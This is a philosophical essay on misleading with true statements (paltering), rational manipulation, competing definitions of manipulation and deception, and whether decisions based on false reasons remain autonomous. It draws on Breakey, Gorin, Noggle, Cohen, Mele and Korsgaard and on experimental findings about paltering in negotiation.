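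The crucial assumption, which Kamenica (2019) makes explicit, is therefore that the target understands how the evidence is generated. Suppose the judge wrongly thinks that the investigation incriminates only one innocent defendant in seven. Out of 100 defendants, she would expect it to incriminate 30 guilty people and 10 innocent ones, so each incriminating result would raise her probability of guilt to 0.75. In fact, it incriminates 60 people, half of them innocent. Her average probability of guilt is then 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, although only 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor reported every result truthfully, but if he encouraged her mistake about the investigation's design, he deceived her.

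### What listeners expect a speaker to mention

Most listeners know much less than the judge about how a speaker chose what to say. They rely on a general expectation that he will mention whatever matters. *A Too Intimate Internet* (Mitchell 2024) explains this expectation using the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. Suppose a driver asks the way to the station, and you truthfully say that it is at the end of the next road. You don't mention that the road is one-way and that he can't reach the station by car that way. He will assume that he can drive there, because he expects you would have told him otherwise.

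A speaker can openly decline to follow this rule, for example by saying he would rather not discuss a car's repairs. He misleads people when he breaks the rule while letting them think he is following it.

Politicians can mislead in this way by telling different audiences different things. Mitchell and Douglas discuss an example from Claudia Mills, in which a politician promises jobs in a blue-collar neighbourhood but doesn't tell its conservative voters that he supports gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian lobbying group about that support, but not about his plan to cut funding for AIDS research. He announces the cuts to Citizens Against the Deficit.

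Mills thinks this is acceptable because a politician can't discuss every policy at every event and may reasonably concentrate on what his audience cares about most. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the politician avoids medical research because discussing it would lose him votes, not because his audience cares more about other topics. The lobbying group may care just as much about medical research as about gay rights.

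In Mitchell's own example, Peter is a candidate who prides himself on his honesty and campaigns online using only well-reasoned arguments based on evidence. He collects data on voters and shows each of them only the arguments likely to work on that person. He can't excuse this by saying that time is short, because each voter sees the same few arguments again and again. He could have used the same number of messages to show everyone his whole case. Mitchell thinks Peter misleads voters about what kind of candidate he is, because they assume they have seen more or less everything he stands for.

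### Withholding a truth to protect the truth

Daphne wants Charles to believe something false, but people also leave things out to lead someone to a belief they themselves think is true. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She avoids mentioning them because she thinks his wariness would be mistaken.

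In what Breakey calls "rational manipulation", a persuader wants to convince someone of a claim that she sincerely thinks is true and justified. She deliberately leaves out a true point that he might take as important evidence against the claim, because she fears it would mislead him. He has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Breakey has three objections, all based on autonomy. One is that Bob has not consented. He presumably wants to judge the question using everything he would consider relevant, and Anna's method works only if he doesn't know about it.

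Another is that Anna fails to respect Bob's *epistemic autonomy*, his ability to weigh reasons for himself. She could have told him the facts and explained why she thinks they don't matter, but she decided the point for him. There are also practical risks. Bob may drop his new belief if he learns the facts later, and he may stop trusting Anna. If he does tend to misread such facts, he has lost a chance to learn from the mistake. Anna may be the one misreading them, and keeping them from Bob makes it harder for him to correct her.

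The remaining objection concerns *personal autonomy*, a person's right to run his own life. Anna isn't entitled to control Bob's thinking, even if she reasons much better than he does. Breakey adds that people value working things out for themselves, and not just as a way of getting the right answer.

Someone might object that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could have looked up the facts. Breakey answers that Bob doesn't know there is anything to look for. We also don't excuse a liar just because his victim could have checked.

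A more serious reply is that true beliefs matter. The philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists should sometimes conceal how science works. He thinks laypeople idealise science, so they may lose confidence in sound climate findings when they learn of normal practices such as leaving out some data sets. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as instruments. He allows that good consequences might justify rational manipulation in rare, urgent, high-stakes cases, but not in ordinary life.

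Breakey accepts many other omissions, mostly because the listener has good reason to expect them. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some information from them, such as a defendant's past misconduct. Everyone expects salespeople to present only one side, and people in an openly hostile argument can hardly expect help from their opponents. A science teacher doesn't have to bring up conspiracy theories. A speaker who is short of time can keep to the arguments she thinks are best and leave out points her listener already knows. Teachers of young children may, strictly speaking, be rationally manipulating them, but Breakey doesn't think this is wrong. Children have a weaker claim to autonomy, and good teaching eventually enables them to judge for themselves what their teachers left out.

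In other cases it isn't clear what the listener should expect. A newspaper columnist may have an obvious ideological slant but, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to defend one side. A doctor may argue for a treatment, but she also needs her patient's informed consent, so he may expect her to tell him anything he would find relevant. And if your best friend sells cars, you might expect him to be frank with you, while he thinks of you as a customer.

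Breakey includes politicians among the advocates whom people expect to be one-sided. This is a reasonable defence of a candidate who leaves out the case against his policies, since voters can allow for that, but a weaker defence of Mills's politician. Even if the lobbying group expects him to praise his own record, this doesn't help them guess that he is promising cuts to AIDS research at another meeting.

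### Experiments on paltering

Rogers and colleagues tested how well paltering (misleading people with true statements) works. In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development, which the buyer always intended. When the owner asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied that they were residential, or paltered with remarks such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

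| The buyer's answer | Owners who thought the buyer planned commercial development | Average lowest price the owners would accept | Owners' rating of the buyer's honesty once they knew the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million | 2.32 |

The palter misled the owners about as well as the lie and saved the buyer almost as much money. Owners who learned the truth thought little better of the palterer than of the liar. None of the differences between paltering and lying was statistically significant, but with about 27 owners in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

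People are more willing to palter than to lie, even when lying pays better. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people online to imagine selling the car that had twice failed to start. Each seller could either admit the breakdowns, for a 30% chance of a $1 bonus, or give one misleading answer. Some could palter by saying truthfully that the car had started at −5°F last week, for a 60% chance of the bonus. Others could lie that the car had never had problems, for an 80% chance. Of those who could palter, 71% did, compared with 55% of those who could lie. People also rated the palter as more ethical than the lie, at 4.05 versus 2.12 on a seven-point scale.

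In a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they told outright lies. This survey calls for some caution. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Historic punishment* reports that Harvard has revoked the tenure of one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, over accusations that she falsified data in other articles. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for the paltering studies, three of her four co-authors state that she helped with this survey but not with the other studies, and the fourth did not know.

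Palterers also judge their own honesty more favorably than their targets do. In an online version of the land negotiation with 98 pairs, the researchers told some buyers to palter and others to answer honestly. Buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but the sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8. Among buyers who reached a deal, those told to palter made $1.6 million more than those told to be honest, but 15% of the paltering group's negotiations failed, compared with 2% of the honest group's. When the researchers included failed negotiations, the two groups' average profits were almost the same. The comparison is rough, because 20% of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway.

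Paltering seems less ethical when it answers a direct question. In another experiment with 255 people, those who imagined paltering in reply to a question about the engine rated their own ethics at 2.74 out of 7, while those who imagined volunteering the same misleading truth rated theirs at 3.41.

These results don't show that the targets reasoned badly. A company's record of building only homes is some evidence that it will build homes again. A very alert owner might have noticed that the buyer hadn't quite answered the question, but people often answer indirectly without meaning to mislead.

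### Is a partial reason a real reason?

The tea merchant's four favourable results are real reasons to believe that the tea works. The six unfavourable results alone would give odds of 1 to 64, a probability of about 0.015. Adding the favourable ones raises this to 0.20. The favourable results still count when all the evidence is in, but the unfavourable ones outweigh them. The same is true of the car's start at −5°F.

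Daphne's facts are different, because once someone has seen that the shop is closed, its usual hours give her no further evidence about whether it is open. Mitchell and Douglas describe these as facts that would count as evidence "if the shop were open". Taken literally, this implies that they are not evidence, because the shop is closed. In that case, Daphne has given Charles no reasons in their sense, so her case doesn't meet their conditions.

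It would be better to say that the shop's hours are evidence for Charles, given what he knows, but not for Daphne, given what she knows. This preserves their verdict but implies that whether a fact is a reason to believe something can depend on what else a person knows. It also applies only to Charles's reasons for belief. The usual opening hours are no reason to *walk* to a shop that is closed, just as a host's assurance that a glass contains water is no reason to drink the poison in it.

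The truth condition therefore allows a good deal of deception. It excludes the honest friend who misremembers the figures about smoking but includes the merchant who carefully picks his four results. A defender of the condition could argue that people who palter rely on an unstated falsehood. When the car seller answers a question about problems by describing the cold start, the buyer assumes that he would have mentioned any breakdowns. That assumption is false, and she might not have bought the car without it, so he hasn't persuaded her *only* by giving her reasons. This account works well for misleading answers to direct questions, but less well for Daphne's case, because Charles could infer from the hours and the day of the week that the shop is open, without assuming that she knows anything more.

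We could also keep the truth condition by requiring that the reasons support the conclusion once we take all the facts into account. This excludes both Daphne and the merchant. But suppose an honest researcher ran only four tests of the tea, all favourable, and has never heard of six unfavourable tests by other people. She presents the same results as the merchant, so the stricter condition excludes her too. To distinguish her from him, we have to ask what each knew and chose to leave out, which is a question about good faith.

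The good-faith condition must also be worded carefully, because Daphne believes every fact she tells Charles. She fails the condition if it requires her to think that her reasons are good enough given everything she knows. But that requirement would also exclude the barrister who offers a real reason for doubt while privately thinking that her client is guilty. A more plausible condition would require persuaders either to meet this standard or to be open about arguing one side, as the barrister is but Daphne is not.

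Anna is harder to classify. She thinks her reasons are good enough and the facts she left out are irrelevant, so she meets the standard. But she hides from Bob that she is choosing what he hears. If good faith always requires being open about this, she has not rationally persuaded him, even if every reason she gave was true and her conclusion was right.

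## Is deceptive argument a kind of manipulation?

Breakey calls Anna's treatment of Bob "rational manipulation". That phrase contradicts itself if manipulation must bypass or subvert the target's ability to reason, because Anna gives Bob reasons and relies on him to weigh them. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes this view of manipulation as dominant among philosophers and argues that it is false.

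Gorin uses "the ability to reason" to mean the capacities to check and revise beliefs by the rules of logic, judge options by what one believes and values, adjust to new information, and act on conclusions about what one has most reason to do. He suspects that philosophers like the view partly because it fits many examples, and partly because they think of manipulation as bad and rational persuasion as good, and infer that rational persuasion can't be manipulation.

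Brainwashing fits the view well. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean wants a professor named Beth to work harder, so he hires psychologists who brainwash her into becoming a tireless scholar. Beth's reasoning plays no part in the change.

Deceptive argument doesn't work like this, because the car seller's lie is useless unless the buyer can reason from it. So either deceptive argument is not manipulation, or someone who reasons normally can still have her reason "subverted".

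### What it could mean to subvert someone's reason

Gorin imagines a presidential candidate, Jones, who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones quotes Scripture in his speeches, although he is very sceptical about God and the Bible. He wants these voters to infer that he is like them and to treat that as a reason to vote for him. His plan depends on their ability to draw this inference, so if he manipulates them, he does so without bypassing their reason.

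Perhaps a manipulator subverts his target's reasoning instead. He can put people in a state of mind in which they can't reason properly, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law that will tighten their own grip on power. He can also exploit a weakness that is already there. In Gorin's example, Dr Rasmussin has a 90-year-old patient who demands an expensive treatment that he considers futile and has already decided not to give her. He could tell her that 90% of patients survive it, but he tells her instead, just as truthfully, that 10% do not. She decides that the treatment is too risky and "refuses" it, and she still thinks well of her doctor. His choice of wording manipulated her by exploiting a bias that he didn't create.

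A defender of the view could answer that the doctor prevented his patient's reason from doing its job. If that job is to help her get what she wants, given her own beliefs and values, he clearly did. She thinks any treatment that might prolong her life is worthwhile, but she turned one down because of how he phrased a statistic.

Gorin's next case involves a man named Jacques, who believes in God and thinks that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit money when Jacques dies, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James seems to have manipulated Jacques, even though he did not frighten him or exploit a bias, and Jacques's decision follows from what he believes and values.

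We could reply that reason has a broader function, which is to guide people towards what the facts support, whether or not they know those facts. Even if there is no God, that presumably did not justify Jacques's suicide, so James led his cousin's reason astray. This reading also covers the lying car seller, who uses the buyer's good reasoning to steer her towards a bad car. It works less well for the friend who exaggerates the dangers of smoking, because although he deceives the smoker, he leads her towards something she has excellent reason to do.

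Gorin's final objection is about people who use good reasons. A man plans to tell a friend a lie in two months' time, but it is so outrageous that she may not believe it. To win her trust, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and true information that she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Although the man gave her only good material to reason with, Gorin thinks that he was manipulating her the whole time and that she could reasonably say so if she later read about the plan in his journal.

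Gorin adds the case of Candidate Green, who runs for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions but knows she can't win on that issue. She asks pollsters which other policies are popular, argues well for them and wins, and then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones. This case is less clear than the future liar's, because a critic could say that Green misled people by playing down what she cared about most.

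### Bad reasons and levers

Claudia Mills's account of manipulation seems to fit deceptive arguments well. She holds that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. The seller who denies the breakdowns does this, as does one who knowingly misuses a statistic, but the seller who honestly repeats the previous owner's story does not.

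Gorin thinks Mills's account needs an amendment to cover James, who never tells Jacques that atheism is a reason to die. Jacques already believes that, and James takes advantage of it. So the account would have to include people who exploit a mistake the target is already making.

His main objection starts from Mills's own remark that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers". If a manipulator cares only about whether a reason will work, he will use a good one when it works better. The future liar does this, and he doesn't disguise anything bad as good. So Mills's description of the manipulator's attitude covers more people than her definition does.

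Mills could keep the definition and deny that the future liar's sound arguments are manipulation. Whether this is plausible depends on what we think he manipulated his friend into. Suppose he used correct figures to show her that one mortgage was cheaper than another. After reading his journal, she would have reason to stop trusting him, but no reason to change her mortgage. He used the argument about mortgages to manipulate her into trusting him, but it doesn't follow that he manipulated her into her opinion about mortgages. Gorin, however, thinks the good choices she made on his advice were partly products of manipulation.

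Another difficulty is how to judge whether a reason is bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers go by the manipulator's own opinion and others by the facts. Ibbieta thought he was giving his interrogators a bad reason to search the cemetery, although it was a good one, so he was trying to manipulate them by the first standard but not the second. Going by the manipulator's opinion is awkward when many people produce the message. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement and may disagree about whether its reasons are any good.

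Gorin's own proposal, in a 2018 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, is that manipulation is "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". A natural test of tracking is what the persuader would have done if his reasons had been bad. An honest adviser who found a mistake in her argument would withdraw it. The future liar gave good advice, but he gave it to win his friend's trust, and he would have kept using a bad argument as long as it did that. Deceptive arguments easily fail this test, because the persuader offers reasons he knows are bad.

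The proposal may count too much as manipulation. A barrister chooses her arguments because they help her client, and she would have argued the other side if it had hired her. If she is not a manipulator, that may be because the trial as a whole tracks reasons, with an opponent to answer her and a jury that expects one-sidedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the further problem of which reasons an influence has to track. The friend who exaggerates the figures about smoking ignores the evidence about how dangerous it is, but he is responding to the smoker's real reasons to stop.

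Massimo Renzo's version of the idea handles the friend's case better. Renzo holds that a manipulator uses people's rational capacities to make them either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The smoker does the right thing, but because of figures that her friend made up. Michael Klenk holds that a manipulator is careless about whether his method of influence shows people any reasons to do as he wants. That would include the car seller who says "never had problems" without opening the service record. Mills's definition leaves him out because he doesn't *know* that his reason is bad.

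### Manipulation as causing mistakes

The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) held in *Manipulative Actions* that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet. A belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. In his view, a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards as the manipulator understands them, just as a liar tries to make someone believe what the liar thinks is false. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant recent attempt to clarify the subject.

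The account had trouble explaining pressure. A child who nags his parents for an ice cream doesn't give them a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) answered that manipulative pressure works only when people act *akratically*, or against their better judgement. The parents buy the ice cream even though they still think they shouldn't. That is also a mistake, so Noggle could describe both trickery and pressure as attempts to get someone to make a mistake.

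In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes, a view he calls the Mistake Account. A false premise introduces a mistaken belief, even if the target reasons perfectly from it, and a fallacy introduces a mistake in reasoning. Noggle can therefore count both as manipulation without showing that a lie damages anyone's ability to think.

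Gorin made two objections to the 1996 version. One is that it overlooks well-meaning manipulators, who want people to do what they really have reason to do. This objection doesn't seem to apply, because Noggle's definition is about beliefs, desires and emotions, not the resulting behaviour. The friend who exaggerates the figures wants the smoker to do something wise, but he gives her a false belief to bring it about.

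The other objection is that manipulators sometimes use reasons they think are good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Noggle suggests here that the Mistake Account can also be stated in terms of tracking reasons. This would bring his account close to Gorin's, but we would still need to find the mistake that the future liar causes.

The friend's mistake is most plausibly about the future liar's intentions. She thinks he is giving her advice because he wants to help, when he is really preparing to lie to her. The philosopher Radim Bělohrad argues that manipulators always pretend to have intentions different from their real ones, which would mean that cases like this involve a mistake. Gorin rightly emphasises that the friend had good reason to trust the future liar, but a well-supported belief can still be false. On this reading, he manipulates her into trusting him but does not manipulate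 her opinion about mortgages, which seems right.

The reply is less convincing for Candidate Green. Her voters may assume she believes in her popular policies, but if they wanted the policies and didn't care about her motives, that mistake did not affect how they voted. On the Mistake Account, influence is manipulative only if it works *by* introducing the mistake. Noggle may have to say that Green is cynical but hasn't manipulated these voters, at least not by arguing for policies they were right to want.

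### How much of deception is manipulation?

On Noggle's account, anyone who succeeds in deceiving someone also manipulates them, because a false belief is a mistake. Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville also describe deception as "covert manipulation". Bělohrad and Robert Goodin hold the reverse, that all manipulation is deceptive. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, rejects both positions and argues that deception and manipulation only partly overlap.

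Cohen argues against Bělohrad by pointing to manipulation that everybody can see. In one example, a mother asks her daughter how she can do this to her own mother after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter knows that her mother is playing on her guilt, but it works anyway. Bělohrad answers that an influence we see through and still can't resist is really coercion. Cohen replies with the example of the attractive sales representatives whom drug companies send to doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are there, and the visits still affect what they prescribe, but nobody would say that the representatives had coerced them.

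Cohen also argues that manipulators can hide their intentions without deceiving anyone. In one case, Isaac has had a stroke and feels worthless. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and was about to buy one, but she remembers that he used to be proud of his carpentry and asks him for help so that he will feel useful. Cohen thinks that she manipulates Isaac without deceiving him, because she does need a shelf and neighbours don't owe each other an account of their motives. But she expects him to believe that she came for help, and her plan depends on his believing it. If deceiving someone means intentionally giving him a false belief, Nicole has deceived Isaac.

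In the other direction, Cohen describes two deceivers who don't manipulate anyone. One of them, Larry, answers people's questions with beautiful made-up stories because he enjoys inventing them, and he doesn't care what effect they have. Cohen says Larry deceives his listeners without trying to influence them. This example depends on an unusually broad notion of deception, since most definitions would require Larry to intend his listeners to believe him.

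The second deceiver, Smith, is a better example. He wakes up grumpy, and when a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market, he says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation, although he knows the answer. He intends to cause a false belief and succeeds, yet Cohen thinks it would be odd to call this manipulation. People commonly describe a manipulator as someone who pulls strings or pushes buttons, which takes some attention to the other person and some idea of how she works. Smith pays the passer-by no such attention. Cohen admits that this is not decisive, and Noggle would presumably reply that Smith manipulates the man in a small and lazy way.

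If Cohen is right about Smith, some lies told in an argument are not manipulative either. A seller who answers "no" when the buyer asks about breakdowns may be doing little more than Smith does. Someone who builds a deceptive argument usually has to do more, because he has to work out what the target already believes and what she will infer. Similarly, Cohen thinks people who mislead by implication are often more manipulative than plain liars because they have to plan their victim's misinterpretation. Iago, for example, studies Othello closely and chooses each hint to suit him.

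In his 2025 book, Cohen gives up on finding a sharp boundary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. He thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on factors such as how far the manipulator intrudes on the target's thinking, exploits her weaknesses and hides what he is doing. By that measure, Iago's deception of Othello is highly manipulative, and the seller's one-word lie is much less so.

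### False information and faulty judgement

Cohen's ideas about deception go back to *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2017), which argued that a person can intentionally cause a false belief without deceiving anyone. A drug company knows that people associate blue with calm, so it makes its tranquilliser blue. Customers come to believe, falsely, that it is stronger than a rival's identical drug sold in orange pills. The company has told no lies, and a pill has to have some colour. Nor does blue convey a message in the way that a packed suitcase, left where others will see it, conveys that its owner is going on a journey.

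In another example, a shop tells customers that they will pay 3% more by credit card. The shopkeeper next door charges the same prices but describes the difference as a discount for cash, expecting people to conclude that his shop is cheaper. Both notices are accurate. Cohen says the second shopkeeper manipulates his customers but doesn't deceive them.

Cohen explains such cases by distinguishing the *content* of a judgement from its *form*. A deceiver leaves the target's judgement working normally but feeds it false information, whereas the shopkeeper gives his customers correct information and relies on them to misjudge it. On Cohen's view, a deceiver must therefore communicate a falsehood, explicitly or by implication, and the target must take that falsehood to justify her belief.

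On this account, the seller who lies about breakdowns deceives the buyer. So does the seller who answers her question by describing the cold start, because he implies that there is nothing worse to report. In 2017 Cohen was inclined to think that all deception is manipulation, but in 2023 he argued against this view.

The distinction matters morally to Cohen because he thinks we have a strict duty not to tell people falsehoods, but at most a weaker one to make sure they judge well. He also points out that ordinary life is full of harmless manipulation, such as smiling to put someone at ease. But a persuader who designs a fallacy to trap somebody deliberately causes her to make a mistake, which is worse than failing to help her think, and it is hard to see why it is better than lying to her.

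In a 2024 reply, Krstić rejects the argument that compromising a victim's reasoning is manipulation but not deception, while giving her misleading evidence is deception but not manipulation. He thinks the traditional definition of deception, as intentionally causing a false belief, fits our most basic intuitions, so we would need a good argument to give it up. In his own *functional analysis of human deception*, he widens the category further by classing behaviour as deceptive whenever its function is to mislead, even if the person didn't intend to deceive.

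One of Cohen's own examples is a problem for his division between manipulation and deception. A tells B something false and so implausible that B doesn't believe it on A's word. But B thinks A is too cautious to risk saying such a thing unless it were true, and so believes it, as A planned. Cohen classes this as manipulation, not deception, because B's judgement went wrong. Yet B may have had excellent evidence that A was cautious and reasoned from it flawlessly. If so, A gave B misleading evidence and left B's reasoning intact, which is how deception is supposed to work on Cohen's account.

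A related problem arises if the car seller argues fallaciously from his report to the conclusion that the car is 90% likely to be sound, knowing that the right figure is 72%. On Cohen's account, he deceives a buyer who takes his word for the conclusion, because he told her something false. Another buyer works through the argument and makes the mistake he hoped she would make. Her judgement has failed, so he has manipulated her and perhaps not deceived her. But he said the same thing to both buyers, for the same purpose, and gave them the same false belief, so it would be strange if only one of them could complain of being deceived.

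Often the same persuader gives someone misleading evidence and also makes them less able to judge it. Iago makes Othello so jealous that he won't listen to Emilia, and also plants a handkerchief as evidence, which might not have convinced a calmer man.

False information differs from faulty judgement because a buyer can find a fallacy by checking the argument but can't find a false premise that way. Both are ways of misleading her, though, and a persuader who chooses either one means her to end up with a false belief. We can call both methods deception, as Krstić's traditional definition implies, and manipulation, as Noggle's does.

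The table shows which accounts count an argument as manipulation. In the first two columns, the persuader knows that his argument is defective. In the last, he cares only whether it will work.

| Account of manipulation | The premise is false | The inference is fallacious | The argument is sound but insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses reason | No | No | No |
| It puts the target in a state that disrupts her reasoning | Only if it also frightens or upsets her, for example | Only on the same condition | No |
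| It stops her reason from serving her own aims | Doubtful, since her choice fits her beliefs but may defeat her aims | Yes, if it leads her to defeat her own aims | No |
| It stops her reason from guiding her towards what the facts support | Usually, but not if the lie leads her to do what she should do anyway | Usually, with the same exception | No |
| Mills: it passes off bad reasons as good | Yes | Yes | No |
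| Gorin: it deliberately fails to track reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noggle: it works by introducing a mistake | Yes | Yes | Only if it works through a mistake, such as one about the persuader's motives |
| Cohen: manipulation and deception partly overlap | It is deception, and also manipulation if he works on her psychology | Yes, if it works through her faulty judgement | Possibly, since he accepts that people can use rational argument manipulatively |

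Mills, Gorin and Noggle thus agree that the surgeon who argues a patient into an operation with invented survival figures manipulates her, even if she reasons faultlessly from what he tells her. On the form-only view, he also rationally persuades her. Their accounts don't rule this out unless we assume that an influence can't be both manipulation and rational persuasion.

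## Is a decision reached on false reasons the person's own?

Suppose the surgeon's patient compares his invented survival figures with the risk of waiting, asks sensible questions and agrees to the operation. She deliberated, perhaps well, but it doesn't follow that she decided *autonomously* (roughly, that she governed herself in deciding) or that she is answerable if the operation goes badly. Someone who says the decision "was still hers" could mean any of these three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

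### A king with dishonest advisers

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele gives a well-known example of a man who loses his autonomy through lies. King George wants above all to do what is best for his kingdom, but he knows its condition only through his staff. They want to enrich themselves at the people's expense, so they give him false information that leads him to make the decisions they want. He also relies on them to tell him how his laws are working. George deliberates, and nobody has tampered with his values, but Mele thinks he plainly isn't ruling autonomously.

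Weimer explains in *Beyond History* (2009) that Mele considers George "informationally cut off". With the information he has, no plan he could make would be more likely than luck to help his kingdom. Mele also thinks people can fail to deliberate autonomously because their values are not their own, or because they reason unreliably, such as by favouring evidence that confirms what they already think. A persuader who exploits a bias may therefore threaten autonomy differently from one who lies.

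The car buyer is in George's position if her seller says every one of his cars passed inspection, because relying on his word is then no better than picking one at random.

Mele's explanation doesn't cover the smoker whose friend inflates the figures. If she wants to stay healthy, giving up cigarettes is an excellent plan, so the false figures don't prevent her from achieving her aim. If her friend still interfered with her autonomy, we need another explanation of how.

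### Using someone's reason as a tool

Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and that we do so when we get them to act in ways they could not in principle consent to. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) applies this idea to a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The lender can't agree to what the borrower is doing, because he doesn't know what it is. If he sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway, he is giving it away rather than lending it.

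Korsgaard compares lying with force. Someone who uses force treats another person's body as a tool, and a liar treats her reason as one, by working out which considerations will make her act as he wants and supplying them. The smoker's friend did this when he decided that she should stop smoking and chose the figures that would make her stop. The fact that she reasoned well doesn't weaken the comparison, since he was relying on her to do so.

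The argument explains why the smoker can complain even though the lie was good for her. But some deceptions that use a person's reason in this way seem harmless. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, imagine a man whose wife is coming home from military service and wants to surprise him. A friend gets him to the airport with a made-up story about needing help. The friend has used the man's reason as a tool but hardly seems to have wronged him.

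According to *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, Korsgaard thinks that Kant's principle forbids lying even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, but that we may depart from it when following it would make us tools of evil.

The Kantian argument also mainly concerns the liar. It shows that he tried to govern another person's decision, but not that she failed to govern it herself. The lie may violate her rights and still leave the decision hers, just as trespassing violates a landowner's rights without changing who owns the land.

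### Can autonomy survive deception?

The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that autonomy doesn't explain what is wrong with deception. Martin and Strudler, who disagree with her, summarise her argument in three steps. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice she sees as justified in her circumstances. Deception doesn't prevent her from doing this. So deception doesn't undermine her autonomy.

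Buss discusses Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, in which Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by pretending to love her, then abandons her. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman says that deceived people act on desires that are not theirs "all the way down". Buss takes this to mean that something outside them caused the desires, and objects that this is true of everyone who falls in love, since the person they love has influenced them. Martin and Strudler accept this point but doubt that Herman meant anything so implausible.

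Honest mistakes provide better support for Buss. The smoker whose friend misremembers the figures may reason exactly like the smoker whose friend distorts them. We don't normally think an honest mistake makes a decision less the person's own. If the first smoker's decision is autonomous, it is hard to see why the second's isn't.

Martin and Strudler argue that serious factual errors can reduce autonomy even when nobody is to blame. In their example, you have accidentally fallen into a laboratory vat, where machines have stripped away your body and kept your brain alive. You think you choose pancakes for breakfast each morning, but there are no pancakes and you have no mouth. They think this choice is less autonomous than one might like. In their view, the deeper a person's factual error, the less her choice expresses her autonomy, unless the error is her own fault or part of a reasonable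 gamble.

They added these exceptions because of Christopher Columbus. As they tell it, he hoped to reach India and relied on the best evidence available, but knew he might be wrong. They consider his choice autonomous because he was taking a reasonable gamble. They think it would also have been autonomous if he had ignored the evidence and trusted an astrologer, because he would have been responsible for his own bad reasoning.

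This last verdict seems to rest on confusing autonomy with responsibility. If a false belief makes someone less able to govern her life, it should do so whether she got it from a source she was foolish to trust or from a skilful fraud. Her foolishness may be a reason to blame her for the outcome, but it doesn't restore any control she lost.

### Does it matter who controls the error?

Weimer rejects another possible reply, that a lie differs from an honest mistake because somebody else controls it. He compares George with a 14th-century alchemist who studies what was then known about metals and plans experiments to turn lead into gold. None of the alchemist's plans could have more than a minuscule chance of success, so Mele's condition would count him as informationally cut off too. Weimer finds this implausible, because the alchemist chose his goal and decided how to pursue it.

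Weimer concludes that both men are autonomous but unsuccessful. For autonomy, he requires only that a person have access to information from which she could make a plan that she rationally considers promising and workable, and George meets this condition. The only significant difference Weimer sees between the two men is that George's staff acted immorally, and he thinks this doesn't affect whether George directs his own conduct.

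But another difference is that the alchemist can learn from a failed experiment, because the lead is still lead, whereas George's staff can tell him that his laws are working when they aren't. If he starts to favour a policy his staff dislike, they can alter their reports until he changes his mind. This gives them a power over his decisions that nobody has over the alchemist's, even if their motives are good.

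If the staff were instead honest and their surveys faulty, George would still govern badly, but nobody would be governing through him. The same would be true if a lazy clerk lost half the reports and didn't care what George decided.

Martin and Strudler also argue that when Cordelia trusts Johannes's word about his intentions, she gives him partial control over her decision. People rely on honest advisers too, but an honest adviser says what he believes, while Johannes chooses what to say according to what he wants Cordelia to do.

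*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) discusses theories on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. An obvious difficulty is that natural causes can sometimes do the same damage. Mele imagines electromagnetic fields in the Bermuda Triangle that erase a woman's values and replace them with others. He thinks she is no more autonomous with respect to her new values than if brainwashers had implanted them.

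This seems right, but it doesn't settle what we should say about lies. The woman has lost the values she would have governed herself by, so how she lost them hardly matters. George still has his values, and his staff use them to steer him. These may be different ways of losing autonomy, and only George's requires another person to be in control.

Buss could still object that the two smokers have exactly the same thoughts, but self-government may depend on more than what goes on in a person's head. Two countries could have identical laws even if one wrote its own and a foreign power dictated the other's.

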